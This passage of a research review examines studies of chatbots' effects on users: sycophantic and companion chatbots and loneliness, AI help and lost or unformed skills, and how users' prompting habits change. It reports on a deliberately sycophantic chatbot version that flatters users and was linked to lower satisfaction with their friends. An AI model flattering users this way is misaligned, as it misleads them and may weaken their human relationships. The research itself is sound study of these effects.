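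The study can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot left people less socially satisfied than having no chatbot, because the no-chatbot group completed only the first and last surveys, while the other groups rated their social satisfaction in surveys during the three weeks. The reported difference is between the sycophantic and neutral versions, so the sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, the neutral one may have raised it, or both. The challenging version can't serve as a no-chatbot baseline either, since it is also a chatbot. People who used it felt less understood than those who used the sycophantic one, but the three versions did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being.

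In the last study, 500 people had three exchanges with each of three unlabeled versions and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Such short conversations capture only first impressions, though these may well decide which chatbot people keep.

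The subject of conversation can also change whom people want to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports that in the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% among people assigned daily personal topics, and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among people assigned practical topics. Random assignment of topics makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after change. However, both this result and the lower comfort with human advisers in the five-day DeepMind trial are stated preferences, and the researchers did not check whether participants stopped calling their friends.

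### Feeling understood by a chatbot and by friends

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that satisfaction fell because the sycophantic chatbot made people feel almost as understood as friends and family did. After a chatbot's instant agreement, a friend who needs ten minutes of explanation may seem a worse listener. The researchers tested this idea with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

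The calculation multiplies two estimates. The first is how much the sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between feeling understood by people and feeling understood by the chatbot. The second is how strongly that gap is associated with social satisfaction among people who had the same kind of chatbot. The product is the indirect effect, −0.079 points (margin of error from −0.135 to −0.029), or about 41% of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction. The remaining difference was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

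Random assignment protects only the first part from confounding, because nobody randomly assigned people to feel more or less understood by their friends. Something else could therefore affect both the gap and satisfaction. For example, a woman who has quarrelled with her sister will probably feel less understood by people and less happy with her social life, whichever chatbot she has.

The gap is particularly hard to interpret because it combines two ratings. The sycophantic chatbot seems to have narrowed it mainly by making people feel more understood by the chatbot, since their ratings of other people did not clearly change. Yet satisfaction with other people's company probably depends mostly on how understood one feels by them. Multiplying the chatbot's effect on the gap by the gap's association with satisfaction could then produce an indirect effect even if a flattering chatbot did not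 change how anyone saw their friends. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain the lower satisfaction on its own. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparison with people matters, but the same result would be expected if the gap's association with satisfaction came mostly from the ratings of other people.

Another possible explanation is that a sycophantic chatbot damages users' relationships by taking their side in quarrels. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with another 1,099 people and found that one conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. However, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) found that people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These results may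 both be correct, since people can understand why a friend is angry and still decide not to apologise.

### A year with Character.AI

Three weeks may be too short for friendships to lapse. *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long survey of people who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, lost 63% of its 1,182 participants. This was mostly because nearly 60% of the original group had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and the researchers could not contact them. Of those they could still contact, about 92% took part again.

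However, the people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, reported lower well-being and were more likely to be single than those who did not return. The Heckman correction for dropout is most credible when some variable predicts who returns but does not affect the outcome. The number of tasks people had already completed on Prolific strongly predicted their return and has no obvious connection with their happiness a year later. A connection is still possible, though, because someone who left Prolific after finding a full-time job may also have had less time for Character.AI and more colleagues to talk to.

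Chatbot use at the start had no clear direct link with well-being a year later. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were using chatbots heavily at follow-up had lower well-being. These indirect links amounted to 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers also report evidence that chatbot use displaces time with other people. At follow-up, people who used chatbots more spent less time with others in person (coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying these two links gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of chatbot use, which is too small for any individual to notice.

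The larger problem is that the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so the data can't show that contact fell after chatbot use rose, or rule out that something else, such as a move to a new city, caused both. Part of the link between contact and well-being also comes from the questionnaire itself, because three of its six well-being statements concern loneliness, belonging and support from others. When the researchers simulated chatbot use at points between the two surveys, the link between use and well-being weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start.

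### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

More frequent surveys give a better test of whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals. According to PsyPost, 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported using a chatbot socially, which could mean seeking companionship or asking for advice on a life decision.

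Folk and Dunn tested whether loneliness in January predicted a rise in chatbot use by May, which would suggest that lonely people seek out chatbots. They also tested the reverse, whether chatbot use in January predicted a rise in loneliness by May, which would suggest that chatbots make people lonelier. Both patterns appeared with the single question about emotional isolation, but only the first appeared with the broader measure of social connection. Dunn attributes the difference to connection being a more stable part of a person's self-image and therefore harder to shift. Alternatively, the single question may be noisier and the second pattern partly due to chance. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

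Showing which change came first does not rule out a third factor that caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events such as moving house or becoming a parent. Breakups tended to precede a drop in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link between the two. A depression that deepens over several months is harder to rule out. It could lead someone to a chatbot early on and leave them more isolated later, whether or not the chatbot contributed.

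Lasting differences between people can also distort this kind of analysis, because some people are consistently both lonelier and more drawn to chatbots. One remedy is the random-intercept cross-lagged model, which estimates each person's usual level on each measure and tests whether a departure from that level on one measure predicts a later departure on the other. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this model to 1,923 older Dutch adults over about ten years. It examined internet use that connects people with each other, not with chatbots. More of this use predicted slightly less loneliness later (β = −0.07), but the number of people they were often in touch with did not explain the link.

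The model needs plenty of good data, and it failed to reach a stable solution in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a study with three surveys. The researchers used a simpler version, which can't fully separate lasting differences between people from change over time. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness between the second and third surveys. It also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

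*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) found similarly mixed results in social media posts. The researchers matched users of companion chatbots with similar people and compared how the two groups' posts changed. Users wrote more about other people, as the supplement account would predict, but also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching makes the groups alike only in what the researchers could observe beforehand, so a crisis that began just before someone downloaded the app, and perhaps led them to it, could still explain some of the increase in loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

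### Trials in which loneliness fell

The strongest evidence that chatbots help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). Participants reported how lonely they felt before and after a session with a companion chatbot. Loneliness fell about as much as it did after talking to another person, and more than after watching YouTube videos. In a separate study, the chatbot reduced loneliness consistently over a week. People also underestimated how much it would help them.

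The researchers then compared a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very limited chatbot. The relief depended on how well the chatbot conversed and especially on whether people felt heard. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that a similar feeling leaves people less satisfied with their friends. A conversation can both comfort someone at the time and slightly raise what they later expect of a friend.

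Other trials found less benefit. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and others in which university students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. The science writer Lila Metko reports that the trial lasted two weeks.

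*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found no overall effect on loneliness in a 21-day trial. With only 155 people in the analysis, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, several times the effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. People assigned to the chatbot, Replika, reported a stronger desire for company than the word-game players did after one and two weeks (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale in the first week), but not after three. The chatbot may have made them want human company more, or it may have failed to satisfy a desire they already had.

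The same trial shows why researchers shouldn't simply ask users whether a chatbot has helped their relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day). Their scores on a separate questionnaire about their social lives showed no such pattern.

### Duration, type of user or comparison group

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
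|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One session | Videos, or another person | Fell more than with videos, about as much as with a person |
| Li, Dunn and others | Two weeks | A journal, or a fellow student | No better than the journal; the student helped most |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | Fell slightly more without AI for two weeks |

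Duration may explain the differing results, because the clearest relief comes from single sessions and the warnings come from studies lasting months. One exception is an experiment described in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, in which a Replika group was less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. The researchers also encouraged teachers to talk more with participants and attend to their psychological needs, so the chatbot was not the only source of support.

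An apparent effect of duration may also come from the questions researchers asked. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness immediately before and after a conversation, while Guingrich and Graziano's questionnaire included statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone". A pleasant ten-minute conversation is unlikely to change how people respond to such a statement. In the steering-vector trial, participants likewise felt better briefly after warm conversations, but their emotional health did not improve over a month.

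Studies disagree about whether chatbot use is linked to better or worse outcomes for lonely or isolated people. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had weak human ties, though the users who depended on it most were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and well-being was most favourable among the loneliest. But Stanford HAI reports that Character.AI users with few friends who sought emotional support had lower well-being. These groups differ in age, culture and the app they used, and the surveys can't show what the chatbot caused. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned chatbots at random and found no sign that the effects were concentrated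 among people with weaker social ties.

The comparison group explains more of the disagreement. A chatbot compares well with a YouTube video, no better than equally with a journal or a word game, and in Li and Dunn's trial, worse than a fellow student. The one result that doesn't fit is De Freitas and colleagues' finding that a chatbot was about as good as a person. Their comparison covered a single conversation, whereas two students who talk for a fortnight have time to become friends. The realistic alternative to a chatbot also varies by user. It may be television for a widower awake at night but the person next door for a student in a hall of residence, so a trial that compares the chatbot only with videos provides little evidence about its effect on the student.

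## Measuring effects on skill and independent effort

A chatbot can replace both other people's company and a user's own effort. A student who gets help from one may hand in better homework, but researchers can't tell from the homework whether she could do the next exercise alone. To find out, they have to take the chatbot away, give her new problems, and compare her results with those of people who never had it.

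A fall in performance when people lose access to a chatbot doesn't show that they have lost skill. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the immediate difference between working with and without a tool the "tool-removal cost". It measures how much the tool contributes at that moment. Even a cook with good knife skills chops more slowly when her food processor breaks. Trattner's test of lasting effects compares how people who practised with AI and people who did something else perform on new tasks after a delay. If the second group practised unaided, a lower score in the AI group may mean only that it learned less. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers also need to know how good they were before they used AI.

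Companies' usage records can't replace such tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that these records mostly show people using skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether they are forming new ones.

### Fractions and reading without the assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with people in the United States. In each trial, one group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the control group never had AI. The assistant already had the solution to every problem, so a user could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and participants did three more problems alone. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

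| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group against control | Skipped, AI group against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% against 74% (d = −0.45) | 20% against 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% against 77% (d = −0.20) | 10% against 7%, possibly chance |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% against 89% (d = −0.42) | 8% against 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three with the assistant's help. Exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the control group. The second trial instead screened people with a short test before practice, and the gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first trial.

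The evidence on persistence is weaker, because the difference in skipping was not significant in the larger and better-designed fractions trial. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping, so someone who skips a fraction problem in a paid online study may well persist with a task like a tax return, where giving up has consequences.

In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people who had the assistant and said they did not use it solved 89%, although they and the control group had both worked alone. People who used the assistant in different ways may therefore have differed from the start, even though they scored similarly on three easy fraction problems.

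Each trial was a single session of about 13 to 15 minutes, followed immediately by the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. Another possible explanation is that the control group had more practice. The trials can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with daily use.

### Learning a programming library

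In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers spent up to 35 minutes on two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74) and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which was probably useful practice. The study, again a single session, shows that people learned less about something new, but not that they lost any skill they already had.

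Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by what they did.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
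| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The best score is an average of two people's scores, and nobody randomly assigned programmers to these habits. The programmers were also told to finish as fast as possible for a flat $150, so they had less reason to learn the library than a programmer who will need it again next week.

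Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies revealed a general problem for online research. On one recruitment platform, about 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then changed platforms and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, but any who did could have widened or narrowed the gaps the study found.

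### Students who learned more with AI

Access to AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes in a supervised computer room to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who had not, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the other group, which averaged 50.0%. The students used AI in only one session, but the delayed test provides better evidence of lasting learning than an immediate quiz.

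Of these students who used AI, 61% used it only as a tutor, for example by asking for explanations, and 9% only had it do the work. This second group, probably about seven people, submitted highly rated essays in the first session but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later.

The tasks may explain the rest of the difference from Shen and Tamkin's result. The students' main task was to learn, while the programmers had to finish quickly. A clear explanation can teach someone facts about gene editing, but learning to find errors in code probably takes practice.

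Students' own estimates would have been a poor measure of AI's effect. Those who had worked without AI thought that using it would have raised their second test score by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect.

### Repeated use over weeks and years

To study repeated AI use, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, they estimate that taking up AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%. But scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

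This evidence bears much more directly on lasting harm than a 15-minute session does, but the students were not randomly assigned to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues relied on differences in when students started using it, and assumed that those who took it up would otherwise have followed the same trend as those who had not. That assumption would fail if students started using AI because they were losing interest in school. According to Contractor and Reyes, the losses were concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as their classmates scored about as well in exams.

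None of this shows experts losing a skill they once had. The best-known evidence for that comes from colonoscopy, where the AI was not a chatbot. Trattner describes an observational study at several centres that measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. They found them in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes, perhaps in the patients, could have contributed to the drop.

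Trattner also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people discussed with an AI whether claims were true. Their judgments improved while they had help, but their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new items right after the AI's help fell over the four weeks. The study had no group without AI, so harder items or boredom might explain the fall.

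*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an early and widely discussed 2025 study by MIT researchers, recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group. The study covered repeated use over three sessions. In a fourth session, ChatGPT users wrote without it, but only 18 people, divided between two groups, took part. Liu and colleagues cite the study as an example of evidence limited to small samples. Brain activity is also an indirect measure of skill, since weaker connections during writing don't show that someone will write worse later.

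### Chess players who study their defeats

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied more than five years of games on the chess site Lichess. The data cover 52,251 people's games against computer opponents, up to each person's fiftieth. After a game, players could ask a chess program to rate every move and show better ones. The program is not a chatbot, but the setting has a great advantage because players get advice only after a game ends, which makes their next game a test without assistance.

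Players asked for feedback on 21% of the games they won and 11% of those they lost. Overall, past feedback was not associated with the accuracy of later moves. But each loss a player had analysed was associated with a 0.05-point gain in accuracy, and each analysed win with a 0.05-point drop. Average accuracy was about 88 out of 100, so both effects are tiny.

Riedl and Bogert suspected that motivated players study their defeats and also improve for other reasons. When they corrected for this, both effects fell to zero, so they do not conclude that people learn from AI by using it to study their mistakes. De Jong reads the study differently, roughly as evidence that how players used the feedback determined whether they improved.

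The correction is imperfect. It relies partly on whether a player had ever used the feedback before, assuming that those who hadn't may not have known about it. But trying a new feature can also be a sign of motivation. The safest conclusion is that players who analysed their losses tended to improve, though the analysis may not have been the reason.

More generally, De Jong argues that studies that follow people over time mostly measure whether they rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still judge well alone. A doctor who reviews AI-suggested diagnoses may make good decisions every day while getting less practice at reaching a diagnosis herself. To show that this has weakened her judgment, researchers would need to test her repeatedly without AI over months and compare her with similar doctors who had no AI.

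### Designs meant to preserve skill

One approach is to give hints and withhold the solution. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools, students who practised maths with unrestricted GPT-4 did worse in a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely prevented the loss but did not improve on practice without AI. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using AI for help rather than to do the work for them. In four, these learners later scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher on tests than learners who used the same tool without steering.

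Withholding answers has drawbacks. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which withholding them discouraged weaker learners and made them depend on the system more. Students can also get the answer from another chatbot.

A second approach asks for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. De Jong reports that committing to an answer first, and similar ways of making people stop and think, can reduce over-reliance and improve decisions. The benefit is sometimes greatest for people who already enjoy thinking hard. Researchers have hardly tested whether this approach preserves skill. Trattner proposes a trial comparing an assistant that gives its verdict first with one that gives evidence and asks for the user's judgment before the verdict. An early study in two rounds was inconclusive about the difference between such versions after a delay.

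Maier and colleagues tried to make people more aware of how they used an AI assistant while leaving the full answer available. In a single session, 704 British adults practised fractions and then took a test alone. By default, the assistant explained how to approach a problem, and it gave the full answer only when explicitly asked. Some participants saw a short note after each problem about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no more than general guidance, but only 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

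| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with notes | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The notes reduced requests for full answers and raised test scores, although the evidence for higher scores is fairly weak (one-sided p = 0.030). The points did neither. People offered points used the assistant less overall, so they may have given up useful hints along with the answers.

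The small gap between the AI-only group and the group without AI could be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for an answer deterred people enough to limit the harm, since fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a short-term experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant, found that people used more help when the downside of using it was smaller. Those who asked for help did worse once it was removed.

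Any of these designs may work less well with repeated use. De Jong warns that people can learn to click through a prompt without thinking, as they do with security warnings. They may also come to reflect only when prompted. An employer who pays by the number of cases closed has little reason to keep a feature that slows everyone down.

### When giving up a skill is reasonable

Maier and colleagues note that handing work to a tool isn't harmful in itself and can free attention for something more important. On this view, a lower score without the chatbot matters only if the person will need to work without it.

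An invented example illustrates the argument's assumptions. A bookkeeper working alone makes errors in 5% of entries, but would make them in 20% if she let her skill lapse. Her AI tool makes errors in 1% of entries and is available on 95% of days. If she keeps her skill, she also catches half of the tool's errors.

| | Errors per 1,000 entries |
|---|---|
| Never uses the tool | 50 |
| Uses the tool and lets her skill lapse | 19.5 |
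| Uses the tool and keeps her skill | 7.25 |

Giving up the skill is much better than refusing the tool. It may also be better than keeping the skill, depending on how much practice that takes and how much harm the 12 or so extra errors do. Keeping the skill would prevent no errors if the tool were never down and she could not have caught its mistakes anyway. If the tool is down on the day the tax return is due, a yearly average will understate the harm.

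The assumption about errors is often the weaker one. Shen and Tamkin chose programming partly because people still have to find faults in AI-written code, and their AI group did worst at finding faults. A more accurate tool helps, but it also gives users less practice at noticing its mistakes.

The argument also assumes that nothing else depends on the skill. Liu and colleagues object that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator always available. Experienced workers may be at less risk. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which senior lawyers worked better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not improve.

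## Measuring how users' habits change

The average message to a chatbot can grow much longer in a year even if individual users barely change how they write. In an invented example, 1,000 early users each average 10 words per message. A year later, they each average 10.8 words, 8% more, and 1,000 newcomers have joined who have averaged 18 words since their first day. The average for all 2,000 users is now 14.4 words, up 44%, although no individual's average has changed by more than 8%. If the early users had not changed at all, the average would still have reached 14 words.

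Users leaving can have the same effect, for instance if people who write short messages lose interest sooner. The mix of users can also hide a change, because the average may stay the same while old users write less and newcomers write more. And if researchers average over messages instead of people, the result shifts whenever talkative users send a larger share of the messages.

*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 messages that people sent to ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to make public. Among requests for a task, the share that named the task ("translate this") fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. More people pasted in a text without saying what they wanted done with it. Words such as "please" appeared in 16.2% of requests in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025. These changes may have occurred because users learned how little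 they need to spell out, or because ChatGPT gained a great many new users in those two years. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

### Six months of Bing Copilot

Microsoft's records allow a better test, because they show which conversations belong to the same person. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed 11,905 people who used Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine, between April and September 2024. None of them had used it in the previous three months, so most were probably new. Because a random sample would have contained mainly people who tried the chatbot once or twice, the researchers picked about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another 250 or so with at least 50.

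The researchers divided each person's active days into quarters. Between the first and last quarters, average sentence length, which they used to measure the complexity of people's messages, rose by 6–10%. Population-level changes over the same period were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

The arrival of new users accounts for most of that gap. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people who had used Copilot on no more than four days by when they started. These people had had little time to change, yet those who started later already behaved more like the later population. Even in their earliest conversations, heavy users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks than light users did. Most of the difference between the two groups was there before they had any practice, so comparing them would overstate how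 much more sophisticated practice had made the heavy users.

Across all Copilot users, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individuals usually changed much less, and sometimes in the opposite direction. For example, the average conversation grew longer across all users, but moderately active users' conversations grew shorter. The number of different purposes and subjects that individuals brought to Copilot fell by roughly 10–30% from the first quarter of their active days to the last.

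The comparison is slightly uneven, because the population had six months to change and many individuals had less. Someone who joined in August and used Copilot on five days contributes a very short history. Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions. Their result rules out a large shift shared by most users, at least in 2024 and on the fairly coarse features they measured. A few people could still have changed a great deal, which is the pattern that studies of emotional use have found.

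### Wording that settles within five conversations

Individual habits seem to form very early. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 users in WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers separated the request in each session's first message from the wording around it. In "Please could you write a poem about rain", for example, the poem is the request and "Please could you" is the wording.

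People kept making new kinds of requests, about two every three sessions, but their wording settled within three to five sessions. After that, the average person had only two to four ways of asking. To check that this change really developed over time, Zhu and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's sessions. Messages grew steadily more similar to the ones just before them in the true order, but hardly did in the shuffled order. Users leaving the study can't explain this difference, because both versions include the same people.

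Users did not converge on the same wording, so there was no sign that they were all gradually discovering the best way to ask. They tended to keep their own early wording. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 words and phrases, later use was between 5.7 and 49.4 times as common among people who had used the word or phrase early on.

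Zhu and colleagues call this priming, meaning that the first few attempts shape the later ones. A simpler explanation is that polite people say "please" both early and late. The researchers tried to account for this with a statistical model that gives each person their own baseline. But whether someone said "please" in the first five sessions is also fixed for each person, so the model can't really separate a habit formed in those sessions from one the person already had. Zhu and colleagues accept that their data can't establish causes.

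Switching to a new model may disrupt users' habits. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first messages to GPT-4 differed more from their last messages to GPT-3.5 than those last messages differed from one another. However, these people chose to switch, and some may have done so because they had a new kind of task.

WildChat users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on a larger version of the dataset and warn that it over-represents heavy, highly proficient users. Even among its least active users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% were about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among light Copilot users. In the full dataset, 39% of conversations began with one of a set of long templates, and many of these probably came from automated programs. Most of the most common templates appeared after the period that Zhu and colleagues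 studied, but anyone who pasted in the same template every day would still appear to have very stable habits. Researchers also have to identify WildChat users by IP address, which can merge the members of a household or split one person into several.

These faults make WildChat a poor guide to how common any habit is among ordinary users. They matter less for the finding that users' wording settles early, because the Copilot study, which identified users more reliably and covered a broader range of people, also found that individuals changed little.

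### What 300 people's ChatGPT histories show

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a study of donated chats, seems to contradict all this. The researchers asked 300 people for their ChatGPT histories, which contain about 825,000 turns from December 2022 to January 2026. They had GPT-4o label the topics, any personal information, and whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. GPT-4o also recorded whether ChatGPT ended its reply with a question or suggestion and whether the user took it up.

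| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of topics per person (Shannon index) | about 1.0 in May 2024 | 1.7 by mid-2025 |
| Participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month | about 40% in May 2024 | nearly 70% by mid-2025 |
| Average share of a participant's turns that were companion-like | 5.7% in May 2024 | 9.1% by mid-2025 |
| Participants who disclosed personal data | 60–70% at first | over 90% |
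| Conversations in which the user followed a suggestion from the model | about 11% before GPT-4o | almost 50% |

The Shannon index rises as someone spreads their conversations more evenly over more topics. Using natural logarithms, as is usual, an index of 1.0 corresponds to about three equally common topics and 1.7 to between five and six. The topics also became more sensitive. The share of conversations about health was 33% higher with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, the share about mental health was 19% higher and the share of role-play was 186% higher, while the share about programming was 52% lower. These are relative changes, so a 33% rise would take a topic from 8% of conversations to just under 11%.

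### Users, product or sample?

Part of the change clearly came from the product. Several of the trends begin or speed up around May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. From then on, the share of ChatGPT's messages that presented it as humanlike, for instance by expressing feelings, rose from 30% to around 60%. The share of users' messages that treated it as humanlike stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, though the signs Karnam and colleagues looked for in these messages, such as "you", "please" and slang, are rather weak evidence of what users believed. Spoken conversation also became more natural, and 35.2% of spoken turns were companion-like, compared with 13.7% of other turns. Users who had always wanted company might simply have found it easier to get.

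More frequent suggestions from the model could explain much of the rise in followed suggestions, even if no user became more compliant. Karnam and colleagues counted a conversation as one in which the user followed the model if the user took up at least one suggestion. Over the whole period, users took up about 43% of the suggestions they received. Someone who accepts each suggestion with a probability of 43% will follow at least one in 43% of conversations that contain a single suggestion, but in about 81% of those that contain three.

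Counts of people who did something at least once in a month have the same weakness. If each conversation had, say, a 5% chance of becoming companion-like, going from 10 conversations a month to 24 would raise the chance of having at least one such conversation from 40% to 71%, about the size of the rise in the table. The rise in the share of turns, from 5.7% to 9.1%, is better evidence that the kind of use changed, because a share doesn't automatically grow with the number of conversations.

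The study required participants to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so it left out everyone who tried ChatGPT and gave up. Participants' histories covered about 714 days on average, less than two years, so many of them can't have been using ChatGPT in early 2023. The monthly averages therefore describe different groups of people at different times, and the problem of newcomers returns even with the full histories of 300 people. The researchers could have avoided it by following only people who were active throughout, or by measuring time from each person's first day.

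*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, suggests that the donors were unusual. It classified about 1.1 million messages from OpenAI's consumer accounts. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games and role-play. Of the donated conversations, 5.7% concerned mental health and 6.4% role-play. The categories don't match exactly, and one study counted messages while the other counted conversations, but the gap for role-play is too large to dismiss.

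The same large study gives some evidence that people's use does change. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they had signed up and found, contrary to the Copilot result, that most of the shift occurred within those groups rather than coming from new users.

Grouping people by sign-up date rules out newcomers as the cause of a shift toward personal use, but not departures. If office workers who joined in 2023 stop using ChatGPT, or move to an account their employer pays for, the remaining 2023 users' messages will be more personal on average even if none of them has changed their habits. The study covered only consumer accounts, so it could not detect moves to employer accounts. The share of messages about work fell even though daily work messages more than tripled, from 213 million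 to 716 million, because other messages grew eightfold.

The findings are easier to reconcile if wording and purpose are considered separately. WildChat users settled on a way of phrasing requests within days but kept bringing new kinds of requests for as long as they used the chatbot. Someone can type in the same clipped style for two years while moving from questions about spreadsheets to questions about a divorce. The five-day DeepMind trial, which did follow the same people, also found that they disclosed more over time. Copilot users did narrow their range of purposes, but over a few months at most, and many of them used the chatbot like a search engine.

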